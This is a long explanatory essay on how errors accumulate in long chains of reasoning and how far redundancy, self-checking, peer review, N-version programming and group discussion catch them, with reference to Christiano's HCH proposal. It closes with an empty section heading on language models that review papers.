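Suppose each step in a chain of reasoning has an independent 0.1% chance of error. If a conclusion needs two 50-step chains to both be right, its chance of failure is 9.5%. If either chain is enough, the chance falls to 0.24%. With 2,500-step chains, it falls only from 99.3% to 84%. Adding a second route to each short part of a long argument therefore reduces the chance of failure much more than adding a second route to the whole argument.

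Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, analyse how much confidence several lines of argument should give. They model the community of mathematicians as a machine that poses questions and accepts answers with some randomness. Suppose mathematicians accept, one after another, several sets of claims that bear on a possible theorem. Given the sets already accepted, they accept the latest set with probability α if the theorem holds and β if it doesn't. The set is a "proof path" if α is at least as large as β.

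By Bayes' theorem, each new accepted argument multiplies the odds that a theorem is true by α/β, where α is the probability that the argument would be accepted if the theorem were true and β is the probability if it were false. If the odds start even and each argument is three times as likely to be accepted if the theorem is true as if it is false, confidence rises to 75% after one argument, 90% after two and 96% after three. But if the second argument relies on the same doubtful lemma as the first, it will probably be accepted whether or not the theorem is true, so α/β is close to one and the second argument adds little.

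The result follows almost directly from the definition of a proof path, and the hard part in practice is knowing whether an argument qualifies as one. Wolpert and Kinney also measure confidence against what mathematicians in the far future will conclude, and they assume for simplicity that present beliefs match those conclusions. An error that the community never discovers would therefore count as a success. Christiano's definition of considered judgment has the same feature, because it also uses the outcome of a long process as the standard.

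### Proofs as networks

A single proof also contains many routes, because later claims refer back to earlier ones and often share premises. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) examines whether this structure could explain how readers come to trust long proofs. It is a revised version of the paper with the two-route formula and was later published in *Cognition*.

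In their model, a reader either believes or doubts each claim in the proof. The reader considers one claim at a time, along with its neighbours, which are the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. If changing the verdict would make it agree with most of the neighbours, the reader changes it. Otherwise the reader may still change it, with a probability that shrinks as more neighbours agree with the current verdict. Each believed neighbour multiplies the odds of believing the claim by (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, this factor is 99.

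The reader starts with a 75% probability of believing each claim, then goes over every claim about ten times. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that they believe it. Evidence can flow backwards as well as forwards, so a plausible conclusion supports its premises. Philosophers call this backward inference abduction.

Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 formal proofs in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, which ranged from the Pythagorean theorem to the four-colour theorem. They cut most of the larger networks off soon after 10,000 claims. They also traced the references between claims in five texts written for human readers. At an error rate of 1% per step, belief in the final theorem of the Coq proofs ranged from 93.2% to above 99.9%. In 36 of the 48 it exceeded 99%, so the reader trusted the theorem more than any single step towards it. The human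 texts gave similar figures:

| Text | Claims in the network | Belief in the final theorem, in the model | Chance that every claim is right, at 1% error each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's *Elements* | 475 | above 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Apollonius's *Conics* | 446 | above 99.9% | 1.1% |
| Herstein's *Topics in Algebra* | 280 | 95.7% | 6% |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 94.1% | 24% |
| A group theory paper by Orlik and Strauch | 61 | 95.1% | 54% |

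The last column applies the compounding formula, on the assumption that the result depends on every claim in the network.

The model avoids the decay because many paths connect its claims. One claim's influence on another still shrinks exponentially along any single path, but the number of separate paths can grow exponentially with distance, and at some error rate the growth balances the decay. If each link preserved 90% of the influence, for example, the number of paths would have to grow by about 11% per link to offset the loss. As the reader's error rate falls past a critical point, at very roughly 10%, belief rises steeply throughout the proof. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with sudden changes in physical materials.

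A plain chain can't undergo this transition, and neither can a tree in which each claim has a limited number of branches. Christiano's line of 5,000 people is a chain, and HCH is a tree if every copy passes its answer up to one person and nobody asks the same question twice. To get the kind of support Viteri and DeDeo describe, copies of Hugh would have to reach shared intermediate results by different routes and compare them. Dividing a question into subquestions doesn't produce this automatically, so someone would have to plan for it.

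Real proofs have the cross-links because authors reuse some claims many times. Most claims in the networks depend on only a few others, but some support hundreds of times as many later claims as the average claim does. Wiles's proof is an exception. He wrote for specialists and left out many routine references, which may be why the model's reader is less sure of his theorem than of Euclid's.

Doubt can spread through the same links as belief. Modules limit this spread because their claims have many connections to each other and few to the rest of the proof. A reader can therefore become confident of one module while still doubting others. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that this explains why mathematicians distinguish small errors from big ones. An error deep inside a well-connected module can probably be repaired, while an error in a claim that joins two modules may require a wholesale revision.

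Too much trust in backward inference can also undermine belief. For the four-colour theorem, with a 10% error rate in forward steps, belief in the proof rises as backward inference becomes more reliable, but declines once that reliability passes about 99%. The reader then relies so heavily on the conclusion that a passing doubt about it spreads to all the premises, and the forward steps are too weak to restore confidence.

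These results explain how a fallible reader might become certain of a theorem, but that reader could still be wrong. A claim that rests on two premises logically needs both, but in the model, belief in one premise supports the claim even if the reader doubts the other. A path in the network therefore usually wouldn't prove the theorem by itself. A heavily used lemma adds many paths, which raises belief, but if the lemma is false, everything that depends on it loses its proof.

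The outcome also depends on whether the reader starts out inclined to believe the proof. A reader who doesn't can end up believing some parts of the network and doubting others, or doubting the whole proof. Mathematicians might justify that initial inclination by pointing to an author's record or a theorem's plausibility, but neither would show that the proof is sound.

The many connections could still help to find real errors. A false lemma that a hundred other claims depend on has a hundred chances to produce a visible contradiction, while a false claim used only once may never produce one. The model doesn't test this, because Viteri and DeDeo gave it only proofs that mathematicians or proof-checking programs had accepted. They acknowledge that a flawed theorem may lead to many reasonable-looking conclusions and so win belief just as explosively. Invalid proofs might have a different network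 structure that prevents this, but they note that researchers would need a comparable collection of failed proofs to find out.

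## Experiments on how individuals make and catch their own errors

The examples so far assume that a person gets one step in 1,000 wrong and that a check finds 80% of the errors. Researchers who measure these rates in people working alone usually find a higher error rate and a lower detection rate.

### Error rates in careful work

The largest sets of measurements come from computer programs and spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiles four large collections of code inspections, in which programmers check code for errors, and 14 laboratory experiments in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone.

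| Work | Unit | Errors per 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6,000 industrial code inspections | Line of code | 1.9 |
| National Software Quality Experiment | Line of code | 2.0 |
| 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems | Line of code | 3.2 |
| Eight software releases at AT&T, 2.5 million lines | Line of code | 3.7 |
| 14 laboratory experiments | Spreadsheet cell | 3.9 |

Panko puts the usual error rate for simple but nontrivial mental work, such as calculating or writing, at 1% to 5% per action. If the 5,000-step derivation had an error rate of 2% per step, its first draft would contain 100 errors on average.

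The code figures probably understate ε, because inspectors never see the mistakes that programmers have already fixed, and they miss some of those that remain.

Errors in the spreadsheet experiments also seem to cluster. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), which covers a similar body of experiments, reports that 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors and that most had 25 to 50 cells. If errors were independent and 3.9% of cells were wrong, 63% of 25-cell spreadsheets and 86% of 50-cell ones would contain at least one. The reported share is lower, probably because some people or tasks produced many more errors than others.

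Working conditions matter too. In human reliability analysis, engineers estimate how often people who operate equipment will make mistakes. They take a nominal error rate for a task under normal conditions and multiply it to allow for stress and inexperience. Panko reproduces these multipliers from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann:

| Stress | Step-by-step task, experienced | Step-by-step task, novice | Dynamic task, experienced | Dynamic task, novice |
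|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high | ×2 | ×4 | ×5 | ×10 |

A step-by-step task follows a formal procedure, while a dynamic task requires people to diagnose problems and keep track of several things at once. If the nominal error rate is 2%, an experienced person (someone with at least six months' experience) under moderately high stress would err 4% of the time in a step-by-step task and 10% of the time in a dynamic task.

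The doubled error rate under very low stress could apply to Christiano's line of 5,000 people, whose attention might wander over days spent on a single step. However, the multipliers are for equipment operators and may not apply to people doing mathematics.

Experience helps less than one might expect. The multipliers for novices are at most twice those for experienced workers. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports that Panko and Sprague found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it.

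### What counts as a step

These rates depend heavily on what the researchers count. Suppose someone fills a spreadsheet of 1,000 cells using 50 different formulas, gets one formula wrong, and copies it into ten cells. Then 1% of the cells and 2% of the formulas are wrong, but the person made only one mistake per 1,000 cells. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an examination of 50 working spreadsheets in which the average mistake affected about ten cells, as in this example.

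Researchers also disagree about which cells to count. Some experimenters count only cells with formulas, and others count only cells that link spreadsheets, according to the notes to a table in *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008). *The Wall and The Ball* (2008) counts every cell, including those with text, because a wrong label could lead someone to a bad decision. It also cites a survey in which cell error rates ranged from 1.7% to 9.3%.

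The measured error rate also depends on when errors are counted. Some of the experimenters counted errors before participants could correct them, which measures ε. Counting the errors left in the finished spreadsheet measures something closer to the residual error rate.

A high error rate per cell is compatible with a low error rate per operation. If each cell takes 40 operations with independent errors, 3.9% per cell is about 0.1% per operation, the rate assumed in the earlier examples. Errors can be measured per cell or per operation, as long as the length of the chain is counted in the same unit. Applying the per-cell rate to every operation would predict about 40 times too many errors.

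### Which errors people notice

Panko reports that proofreaders find 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors. People who inspect computer code on their own find only 20% to 40% of the errors. A detection rate of 80% is therefore realistic for simple spelling errors but optimistic for reasoning.

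If every check found 60% of the remaining errors and introduced none, the derivation with 100 errors would need eight checks to have at least a 90% chance of being error-free. But some errors are much harder to find than others. Panko describes an experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers found each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. If the same share of the derivation's errors, about 21, were that hard to find, about nine of them would survive eight independent checks.

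In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) asked ten people to think aloud while solving two statistics problems. They told ten people to check each substep in various ways after completing it. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors (45%), and about half of the detected errors were computational. They most often caught an error because a computation gave an extreme value. The instructions to check led them to remove nine errors.

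An extreme value can alert someone to a misplaced decimal point, but many mistakes leave the result looking plausible. Omissions are a common example. In one of Panko's experiments, participants had to work out the cost of a wall that a crew of two would build in three eight-hour days. Many left out the number of workers, days or hours. Forgetting that the crew had two members halved the labour cost, which might not look strange to anyone. Omissions made up 53% of the errors in that experiment and 31% in another. In an experiment by Brown and Gould, 44% of the spreadsheets had errors if omissions were ignored and 63% if they were counted.

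*Thinking is Bad* (2008) separates "Eureka errors", which are easy to prove, from "Cassandra errors", which are hard to prove even after someone detects them. A person working alone may talk themselves out of a suspicion they can't prove.

People may also skip an easy check because their answer feels right. Panko's example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents. Many people never put their answer back into the problem, which would show them that if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost a dollar, only 90 cents more.

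Panko thinks this also explains why people are overconfident about finished work. They remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many they missed.

### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

People may be better at criticising an argument if they don't know that they wrote it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. They then showed participants each problem again with another person's answer and explanation, and let them change their own answer.

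For one problem, the researchers falsely told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as someone else's. When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants claimed to have noticed it, although only about a third of these could identify the problem. The main analysis covers those who had not noticed.

Of these participants, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for invalid answers and 41% of the arguments for valid ones. The share of participants with a valid answer rose from 41% to 62%.

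In a second experiment with 174 people, the researchers asked for a quick, intuitive answer, then asked participants to justify it and let them change it. On the problem later used for the switch, participants changed 17% of their invalid answers and 13% of their valid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's discussion gives 5% for the invalid answers, which supports the same conclusion. The share of correct answers went from 63% to 57%, so having to justify their answers did not help people find their mistakes. But participants who didn't notice the switch, and so took their own arguments for someone else's, rejected 69% of their arguments for invalid answers and 43% of those for valid ones.

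Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the objection that some participants may not have been paying much attention. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so excluding those who noticed left a group with weaker answers. Inattention could explain why people failed to recognise their own words, but it explains less convincingly why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

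The experiment changed two things at once. Participants thought someone else had written the argument, and they thought they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the disagreement is important, because people tend to examine any argument superficially if they accept its conclusion. Someone rereading their own proof of a theorem they believe lacks both of these reasons to be critical. Looking for a counterexample might help, but the experiments did not test that.

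The results are mildly encouraging for HCH, where every checker is another copy of Hugh. The participants had the same knowledge when they judged an argument as when they wrote it a few minutes earlier, yet they rejected about two-thirds of their invalid arguments. Some of the overlap between the errors people make and the errors they miss may therefore come from attitude, which a change of setting can alter. However, the rate of false alarms was high. A checker who objected to 41% of the correct steps in a 5,000-step derivation would make the author recheck about 2,000 correct steps.

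### How mathematicians read proofs

Checking a proof is harder than checking a logic puzzle because the proof's author leaves out many of the reasons that connect one line to the next. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates who judged whether six short arguments were valid proofs.

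Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians reliably rejected them and the students did not, although both groups spent a similar time reading. One argument relied on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Every mathematician rejected this argument, but only 55% of the students did.

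The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about remainders, Inglis and Alcock also counted how often readers looked from a line to the one before it and back again. The mathematicians did this about 15 more times where a line needed a justification from the previous one than where it didn't, compared with five more times for the students. The mathematicians probably worked harder to supply the missing reasons, but eye tracking records only where people look, and the statistical evidence for this particular difference is modest.

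The mathematicians' clear advantage may not conflict with the spreadsheet evidence that experience barely matters, because 250 hours with spreadsheets is very little compared with years of mathematical training, and spotting a false claim about primes takes knowledge as well as care. Prompting can also help. Weber (2008) describes a study in which eight undergraduates at first judged proofs no better than chance, then improved as the interviewer's questions made them reflect.

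General instructions to check may have less effect. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) found negligible differences between the eye movements of people reading to judge a proof and those of people reading to understand it.

Mathematicians may not know how they check proofs. Some that Weber interviewed said they first skim a proof for its structure and then go back for the details. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, mathematicians spent on average half their reading time before first looking at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements didn't show this. The proofs were short enough that skimming might have been pointless, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* describes a later study of entire research papers that also found no evidence of skimming. Anyone who wants to teach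 or copy expert checking therefore can't rely on experts' descriptions alone.

### Disagreement about what is valid

The 12 mathematicians agreed much less about the other three arguments. Five rejected one that earlier researchers had treated as a genuine proof, and the group split six to six on another. Some objections were about presentation, while others were mathematical, such as the complaint that it was unclear which definitions an argument about the number e used.

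Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument in undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

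Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. If people had accepted the argument only because they overlooked a flaw, many should have changed their minds once they saw the flaw. But they might have been reluctant to give up a judgment they had already made. In *Mathematical proof*, Giaquinto (2016) argues that the data do not support such a striking conclusion.

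Later evidence suggests that the disagreement is limited. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they considered atypical, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) also found that mathematicians broadly agree on how to explain what a proof is.

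*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* found that mathematicians' evaluations of identical arguments also depended on who they thought had written them. Nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments that the researchers attributed to either mathematicians or undergraduates. Judging them differently may be reasonable, since a professional who omits a step can probably supply it and a student may not be able to. As a result, two competent readers can count different numbers of errors in the same proof, particularly when the errors are gaps that someone could fill.

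### How notation helps and hinders

Written symbols reduce how much a person must remember. Someone multiplying 347 by 26 on paper can write down 2,082 and 6,940, then add them without holding either in mind. The written lines also let the person return to one part without redoing the rest.

Good notation can make an omission visible. Suppose the person costing the wall writes a unit next to every number. Three days at eight hours a day is 24 hours, and multiplying by a wage in dollars per worker-hour gives dollars per worker. The leftover "per worker" shows that the person has not multiplied by the number of workers, which would be easy to miss if the result were just a plausible sum of money.

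Landy and Goldstone (2007) asked people to judge whether algebraic equations were valid, and found that they were more accurate when the spacing of the symbols matched the order of operations. In 2+3 × 4, for example, someone who follows the spacing adds first and gets 20 instead of 14. Spacing has no mathematical meaning, so the result suggests that people rely partly on how an expression looks when they apply rules they know.

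Symbols can also draw attention away from the logic. The undergraduates in Inglis and Alcock's study spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and the mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent roughly the same amount of time on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which contain most of the logical connections. Inglis and Alcock also cite a study by Österholm in which undergraduates understood an introduction to group theory better when it was written only in words than when it also used symbols.

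They suggest replacing some symbols with words, such as writing "3 is a divisor of n²" instead of "3 | n²", so that students pay more attention to whether one line follows from another. They did not test this. The better choice may depend on the likely error. Symbols are useful for keeping track of quantities, while words may be better for showing why a conclusion follows.

### From short tasks to months of work

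Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. Participants in Trouche and colleagues' study worked for about ten minutes, and Inglis and Alcock used proofs much shorter than a typical research paper. Someone who works on a problem for months may forget a definition, grow tired, or become attached to a conclusion. But they also have time to set the work aside, try another method, or discover that a result contradicts something they know. Short experiments can't show whether the extra time introduces more errors than it helps people catch.

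Spreadsheets in everyday use offer some evidence about longer work. Panko lists 85 that inspectors examined intensively, usually for several days each, and 94% still contained errors. Two of the studies reported cell error rates of 1.2% to 2.5%, somewhat below the laboratory average. But most of the inspections were commercial audits, and companies may be more likely to pay for an audit when they already suspect a problem.

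Research mathematics is harder to measure in this way because checking takes so much effort. Mohammed Abouzaid, co-editor of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, described the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the main findings of its recent second round, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

Laboratory experimenters can count the errors that participants miss because they usually know the right answer, but nobody has an answer key for new research. Greiffenhagen (2023) reports that mathematicians accept results that hold up over time and that others use. Nobody would count an error that survives this process, so it is much harder to establish how often people catch their errors in months of original work than in a ten-minute task.

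## Experiments on reviewers and groups

People who check their own work miss many errors, so the usual remedy is to have someone else check it. How much this helps depends on how many errors each new reader finds and how often different readers miss the same ones. Researchers have measured the first by planting errors in papers and the second by comparing the failures of separately written computer programs. Other experiments have tested how well groups reason when they discuss a problem.

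### Errors planted in medical papers

In peer review, most journals ask a few researchers in the field to criticise a paper before publishing it. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. A few mentioned four or five, and many mentioned none. Neither hiding the writers' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

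Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger study with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. This is half the 60% that Panko reports for people inspecting spreadsheets.

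Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Both studies counted only what reviewers wrote, so they may understate what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who found one fatal flaw might have recommended rejection without listing the other errors. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, so stopping after a fatal flaw can't explain most of the misses.

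Training reviewers helped a little. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of the medical evidence, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7. It rates this evidence as low-certainty. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

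### How many reviewers would be enough

Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each of nine errors, and their misses are independent. Three reviewers would together miss 0.7³, or 34%, of the errors, which is about three of the nine. Seven reviewers would miss less than 10%. A group would need 13 reviewers to have a 90% chance of finding all nine.

The real number must be higher because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 60% of reviewers would notice each of three errors, 25% each of another three, and 5% each of the last three. The average detection rate is still 30%, but extra reviewers now help much less.

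Average number of the nine errors that every reviewer misses:

| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Some errors much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

In the second case, it would take 66 reviewers to have a 90% chance of finding all nine errors. The reviewers never confer or copy one another's opinions, so their misses coincide only because the same errors are hard for all of them.

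Some reviewers also found many more errors than others. If they were all equally good and found errors independently, the number each found in the first BMJ paper would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4. The actual figure was 1.9, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing. An editor who picks three reviewers may therefore get none of the good ones.

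### Programs that failed together

Measuring how often separate workers fail on the same thing requires a record of every failure of each worker, which is easier to get for computer programs than for reviewers. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, run all the versions on each input, and accept the majority answer. This resembles von Neumann's voting scheme but is meant to guard against design mistakes as well as faulty parts.

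Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to apply 15 geometric conditions to radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

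The experimenters then ran every program on the same million random inputs and checked the results against those of a thoroughly tested reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

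In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write programs from a description. They combined 23 AI models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests.

Results per million inputs:

| | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
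| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Failures of an average program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of an average three-program vote | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The last row follows from the failure rates of the individual programs. Voting among three student programs reduced failures by a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures by a factor of several hundred, to about one per million inputs instead of 40. The AI-written programs gained less from voting on average, although 68% of the possible three-program votes never failed.

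### Why separate work fails together

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students from two universities wrote programs, and some made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong because of rounding. More than one student, when testing whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the 45 faults found involved two or more programs. Each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved students from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them.

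Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Suppose each program has a 3% chance of failing on 1% of inputs and a 0.04% chance on the rest. Each program then fails on about 0.07% of inputs, close to the average for the students' programs. Two such programs would fail together on about nine inputs in a million, 19 times as often as if every input were equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee published a general model of this kind in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is

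p² + the variance of θ

The result equals p², the value for independent failures, only if every input is equally hard. Keeping programmers apart can't remove the variance in difficulty, because it comes from the problem and from what people in general find hard.

Using different programming languages may not prevent joint failures either. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the AI-written programs in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust, out of 429 in total, so nearly all of the same inputs must have caused joint failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues traced many joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson thought none of the students' shared faults came from ambiguity, although both studies used the same specification.

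### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment was small, the programmers were students working without a strict method, and the testing was inadequate. In their own study of six programs, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical. They concluded that a more disciplined process would keep shared errors rare.

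Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that Avizienis had counted identical faults, while a vote fails whenever most of the programs fail on the same input, whatever the cause. They found no sign that he had tested for independence. His programmers also worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, so their programs had little room to differ. Knight and Leveson added that their own programs failed less often than those in the earlier experiments by Avizienis's group for which failure rates were available, but admitted that one of these comparisons might be unfair because the test inputs may have been unusually hard.

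By the time of this reply, a NASA study with 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had also found that the programs did not fail independently. David Eckhardt led it, and John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. An average three-program vote still failed about 30 times less often than an average single program. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on voting for extreme reliability, such as the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours for critical aircraft systems, but had never claimed that voting was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at that level.

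Students writing a few hundred lines of code are a narrow sample, as the critics said. But nobody in the dispute produced a set of programs that passed a statistical test of independence, and the most experienced programmer in the original experiment made several of the same errors as other participants. The safest conclusion for long chains of reasoning is that a second independent attempt helps, but much less than you would expect from multiplying the error rates.

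### Groups that discuss a problem

People in a discussion can correct one another, unlike reviewers who work separately. Psychologists have often studied this with the Wason selection task. The experimenter shows participants four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter then gives them the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

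The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose the 4, but any letter can be behind an even number, so that card can't break the rule.

In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 10% to 20% of participants solved the task alone, and 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, cite this as a dramatic example of a wider pattern that psychologists call "truth wins": if one member understands the problem, the group usually adopts that member's answer.

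Voting would have made the groups less accurate than individuals. If 15% of people know the answer, a majority of a five-person group will know it only about 3% of the time. At least one member will know it 56% of the time, so a group that always recognised the right answer would do far better than one that voted. Some groups seem to do better still by working out an answer that no member had at the start.

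In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in six studies to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the selection task. Most participants, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps.

### Confidence or argument

Groups might adopt the right answer because someone proves it, or because whoever has it sounds most confident. If confidence is the reason, discussion would be a poor safeguard against error, since people are often confident and wrong.

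Trouche and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They gave 42 students three short puzzles, including the one about the bat and ball, then showed them another participant's argument in print, so they could not hear or see how confident its author was. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35.

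The next experiment used a harder problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she isn't, a married man is looking at her. Most people answer that there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

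Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of these could then justify their new answer. Those who had been more confident in their original answer were no less likely to change it. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem at the start changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

To test whether the good argument just sounded persuasive, the researchers altered the problem so that there really wasn't enough information, and showed people the same arguments. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind.

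Trouche and colleagues then had 98 students solve the problem about Paul and Linda alone, and afterwards in groups of three to five. The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where at least one member had solved it alone, the whole group adopted the right answer. In five of these, one person convinced all the others, who had agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

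These figures leave out one group that had a correct member but gave a different answer. The group objected that "married" and "not married" might not cover every case, such as widowers, and the researchers considered this objection defensible. Counting that group as a failure would make the result 11 out of 12.

Students also learned from the discussion. Afterwards, 39% correctly solved two new problems on their own, one with the same structure and one where the right answer was that there wasn't enough information. Students who had just deferred to a confident group member would probably not have managed this.

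*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A mathematician will probably learn more from hearing why a colleague doubts a theorem than from hearing only that the colleague doubts it.

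### When discussion fails

A group settles on the correct answer only if someone can demonstrate that it is correct. Trouche and colleagues had students discuss the Paul and Linda problem in groups, and in 11 of the groups no member had solved it beforehand. Three of these groups worked it out together. The other eight stayed wrong, and their discussion mainly confirmed an answer that everyone already found obvious.

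Groups can follow their most confident member into error, even on problems with a provable answer. Trouche and colleagues cite a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident person's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in seven of the 12 where it was wrong. In another study they cite, by Aramovich and Larson, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer often kept quiet if they weren't confident.

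Guessing may explain part of this. Someone can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without understanding it, and then has no argument to offer. Trouche and colleagues therefore counted answers as correct only if people could justify them. Their results apply to cases where the right answer comes with a good argument, which may be uncommon in research on an open question.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* adds that discussion seems to help most when people share a goal but disagree. Copies of Hugh would share a goal, but if they all found the same wrong answer obvious, they would have nothing to argue about. They might disagree on questions of value but have no way to demonstrate who was right.

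### Language models that look for errors in papers

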